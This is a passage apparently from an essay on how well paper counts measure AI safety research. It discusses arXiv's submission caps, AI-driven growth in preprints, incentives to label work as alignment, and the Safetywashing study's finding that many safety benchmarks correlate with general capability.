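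ArXiv responded by limiting each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time, starting October 1, 2026. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect from authors who use AI. Gault (2026), a reporter at the news site 404 Media, quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about researchers who split one study into several articles. Splitting a study into three papers triples its contribution to a paper count without any additional research. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many of the low-quality papers.

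The limit did not immediately reverse the trend. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. This isn't very surprising, because the limit still allows each submitter 24 papers a year, far more than most researchers write.

The number of papers can grow without their quality falling. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's limit, argues that AI tools and automated laboratories now let researchers get from a question to a result in days instead of months. On that view, arXiv is restricting real science to fit the time its volunteer moderators have. If so, a paper count could measure results reasonably well but effort badly, because each result would take less work than before.

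Growth has been especially fast in arXiv's artificial intelligence section, where submissions rose more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi. Gault gives the sixfold increase for computer science as a whole, but that can't be right. Unless other fields shrank, computer science would have had to make up less than a fifth of all submissions in 2024, and its share was much larger. Some of the AI section's growth may come from authors filing papers there that they would once have put in a neighboring section, such as machine learning.

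AI tools probably explain little of the rise in safety papers before 2025. arXiv submissions grew by an average of about 10% a year between September 2016 and September 2024, compared with about 40% a year since then. The Tracker's steepest increase came at the 2024 conferences. AI tools are more likely to have inflated the counts for 2025 and 2026. Peer review removes many weak papers, but acceptance rates at the Tracker's three conferences have stayed between 20% and 30%, so more submissions still lead to more accepted papers.

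Changes in arXiv's rules can also distort a count. In late 2025, arXiv began accepting computer science review articles and position papers only after peer review. A 2026 count of alignment preprints could therefore miss some surveys and position papers even if researchers wrote just as many as before. In January 2026, arXiv also began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, which could affect newcomers to the field more than others.

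### The incentive to adopt a label

Adding "alignment" to an abstract takes no research, and authors sometimes have a reason to do it. The review criteria for AAAI's alignment track give them one, as do any funder that pays only for safety research and the many safety fellowships that accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Authors needn't be dishonest to respond to these incentives. Someone who makes chatbots better at following instructions can sincerely call the work alignment, but might not have thought of the word in 2019.

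Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked at a related problem. Their title refers to presenting an improvement in a model's general capability as an improvement in its safety. They asked whether common safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to measure progress, rank models differently from tests of general capability. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
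2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. It captured about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score.
3. They compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

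Higher scores mean safer behavior on every benchmark in this table.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
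| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that a user prefers | −66.8% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so MT-Bench behaved much like another capability test, and Chatbot Arena came close. Ren and colleagues used these two benchmarks to represent alignment with human preferences, and concluded that a company could raise its alignment scores without making its models safer. However, more capable models flattered their users more, so a company couldn't expect a bigger model to fix sycophancy.

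A paper that reports a higher MT-Bench score can count as alignment research even if the whole gain comes from a more capable model. Ren and colleagues also noticed that researchers increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning and for improving its mathematics, rather than for specific safety problems. This change in usage would raise the count of papers on scalable oversight even if no more people worked on supervising systems they can't fully check.

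However, research using a benchmark can still contribute to safety despite such a correlation across models. In the study, the Brier score, which researchers use to judge whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. But Ren and colleagues accept that it may still isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. Similarly, a researcher could use MT-Bench to compare two training methods on one model and learn something that has little to do with the model's size.

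The study also tested benchmarks rather than papers, so it doesn't estimate how many authors present capability research as safety research. Its models ranged from very small to very large, which tends to raise correlations of this kind. They also date from 2024 or earlier (Llama 3 and Mixtral, for example), so the exact percentages are now mostly of historical interest. Finding out whether a current alignment benchmark measures something distinct would require repeating the test with current models.

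### What a count can track

Paper counts work best for measuring how attention shifts between topics at one venue, using the same definition throughout and comparing shares instead of totals. If AI tools double everyone's output, the shares stay the same. The tools make shares misleading only if they affect topics differently. Suppose a conference publishes 50 safety papers and 950 others. If safety researchers tripled their output while everyone else doubled theirs, and acceptance rates didn't change, safety's share would rise from 5% to 7.3% without anyone spending more time on it.

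Comparisons between topics in the same dataset are fairly safe. When interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in the Tracker, for example, papers on both topics had gone through the same conferences, reviewing process and classifier, so a general increase in papers can't explain why the topics changed places. The change doesn't show whether more people were working on interpretability.

Counting distinct authors instead of papers would bring the Tracker's data closer to a headcount, because a researcher with ten safety papers in a year would count only once. It still would not measure how much of their time people spend on safety research. A professor who gave occasional advice on one safety paper would count as much as a researcher who worked on nothing else all year.
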